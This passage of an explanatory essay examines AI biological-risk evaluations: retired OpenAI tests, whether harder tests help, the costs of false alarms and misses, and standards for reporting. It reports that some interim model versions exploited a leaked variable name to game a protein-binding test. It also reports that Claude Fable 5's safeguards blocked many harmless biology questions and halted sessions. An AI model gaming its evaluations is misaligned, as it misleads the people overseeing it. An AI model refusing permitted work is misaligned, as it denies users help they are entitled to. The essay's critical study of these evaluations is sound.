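OpenAI also explained why it is retiring two older tests. In one, the model saw five similar proteins and had to work out which would bind to a target. Only one would, but OpenAI didn't tell the model this. Some interim versions of the model discovered it from a variable name containing "single_true". If a right answer means naming exactly that protein, a model that knows there is only one can score 20% by guessing, while one that tosses a coin for each protein would score about 3%. The cut-off was 30%, so knowing this could get a model two thirds of the way to the cut-off by guessing alone.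 Astra scored 0%. Picking one protein at random would have done better, so its score may reflect how many proteins it named more than how well it could tell them apart.

The other retired test measured a win rate. Astra designed DNA sequences meant to bind strongly to certain proteins, and OpenAI compared them with designs from Ledidi, a freely available program. The cut-off was 90%, and Astra won 11.3% of the time. A separate program chose the winners by predicting how strongly each design would bind, so even a model that won 90% of the time might only have learned to exploit that program's mistakes.

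### Should the tests be harder?

Critics object that such tests can show a model is probably safe but never that it is dangerous. Each time a model passes, someone can argue that the real task is harder, and the company writes a new test. Ho and Berg conclude that the tests they reviewed in 2025 don't provide strong evidence that AI enables amateurs to make biological weapons, and that reducing the uncertainty may require harder tests. Some critics want companies to agree in advance on a test so realistic that passing it would justify even very costly measures.

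Harder tests would help, but mainly when a model passes them. The model that passed the easy test now has a 15% chance of being dangerous. If it also passes the hard test described earlier, that probability rises to about 78%, assuming the two tests make independent errors. If it fails the hard test, the probability is still almost 10%, about what it was before either test. The company would then have spent more money without learning whether it could relax its safeguards.

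Ho and Berg point out that a realistic trial can also mislead. It may overstate the danger if it provides a laboratory that an attacker would struggle to get, or understate it if the trial is short and its participants are less determined than an attacker.

The precautionary argument is that a company should act when it can't rule out danger, even if the score is inflated. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Ho and Berg criticize the tests but consider this decision largely justified. These views are compatible because a precaution can be worthwhile even when the evidence doesn't prove danger.

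Ho and Berg note that companies may also have an incentive to test too little, since a worrying result creates extra work and delay. If a company needed safeguards only after proof of danger, it could avoid them by not running tests that might provide that proof.

The precautionary approach works less well once every new model passes the easy tests. For a threshold like CB-2, the decision then rests on expert judgment, and outsiders can't easily tell what would change it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that its November model is still below CB-2. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without that model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz asks what higher number would have led to the opposite verdict, and doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

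Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has put less weight on yes/no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of an earlier system card. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also updates the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. An overall assessment makes sense when no single test is good enough, but it gives a company more room to explain away a bad result. The critics' demand for advance commitments therefore seems most useful at the higher threshold, for new weapons, because the safeguards at the lower one are already in place.

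### What false alarms and misses cost

A company can make two kinds of mistake. It can restrict a harmless model (a false alarm) or fail to restrict a dangerous one (a miss). Let $p$ be the probability that the model is dangerous, $M$ the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and $F$ the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Safeguards are worthwhile if

$$p\,M > (1-p)\,F.$$

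After a pass in the first example, $p$ is 15%, and safeguards are worthwhile if a miss is more than 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm. After a fail, $p$ is 1.4%, and safeguards are worthwhile only if a miss is more than 72 times as bad.

The test therefore affects the decision only if the ratio is between 5.7 and 72. If a miss could contribute to a pandemic and the safeguards are cheap, the ratio is probably far above 72, and the company should use the safeguards whatever the test result. The test matters more for expensive measures, such as withholding a model altogether.

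Claude Fable 5 shows the problems false alarms can cause. When Anthropic released it in June 2026, its safeguards blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Users complained that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. In August, an update cut these handovers by about 85%, mostly to help with everyday medical and educational questions (Anthropic, 2026, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Most of the earlier handovers were therefore unnecessary under the new rules.

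The remaining restrictions affect legitimate researchers most. Making a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the pathogen it protects against, so a request for help making one can look like a request for help making a weapon. Vetted access reduces this problem. Organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

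Misses are harder to measure because a company may never learn of them. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Some of the users belonged to state-backed research groups (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). The cases show that people with relevant training bring risky work to these models, which is a reason not to rely only on tests designed around novices. They don't show how much the model helped, or that anyone was building a weapon.

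The two mistakes also differ in how easily a company can correct them. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's restrictions within two months, but nobody can undo an attack. A company that publishes a model's weights, letting anyone run it on their own computers, also can't add safeguards later, so it needs stronger reassurance before release than a company that keeps control of its model.

The precautionary side has the better argument when a company can adjust the safeguard, as with filters on requests. An inflated score is a much weaker reason for a permanent ban or for denying vetted researchers access, because those measures have greater downsides and the score is weak evidence of actual danger.

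### What companies report about their tests

Readers can judge these decisions only if companies explain their tests. STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They cover the number of questions, the answer format, how safeguards were handled during testing, and how human experts scored. A company should also state which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether it chose them before running the test. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The standard covers only reporting quality, so a clear report of a poorly designed test could still get full marks.

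Reed and colleagues, who also worked on STREAM, applied the standard to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, at least one report fully met 8 and at least one partly met another 8, but no report met the other 7. Results for individual tests were often worse. For any single test, the Opus 4 report fully or partly met at most 11 of 23 criteria, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. All three reports came out before STREAM, so these figures reflect ordinary practice in early 2025, not a failure to follow agreed rules.

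Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the others. However, the experts had taken the VCT in a harder format than the model had, so the model's lead on that test isn't reliable evidence that it outperforms them.

OpenAI was clearer about ProtocolQA. Reed and colleagues praise the o3 report for explaining that OpenAI had replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. The Astra card also gives the format, the cut-off and the origin of the human scores for each High test, so a reader can see why 41% is a fail on one test and 48% is a pass on another.

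Government bodies have made similar recommendations. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED) and partners in other countries, advises evaluators to state what decision a test should inform, which version of the system they tested, and how uncertain the results are.

None of the three reports from 2025 included an example question, a full account of how the testers prompted the model, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Companies may have security reasons for withholding the questions and prompting details, and STREAM lets them share sensitive details with an independent party instead. Security seems a less plausible reason for withholding even a general description of the results that would have changed their conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies publish in advance an indicative set of results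 that would signal a much higher risk, which they could revise as they learn more.
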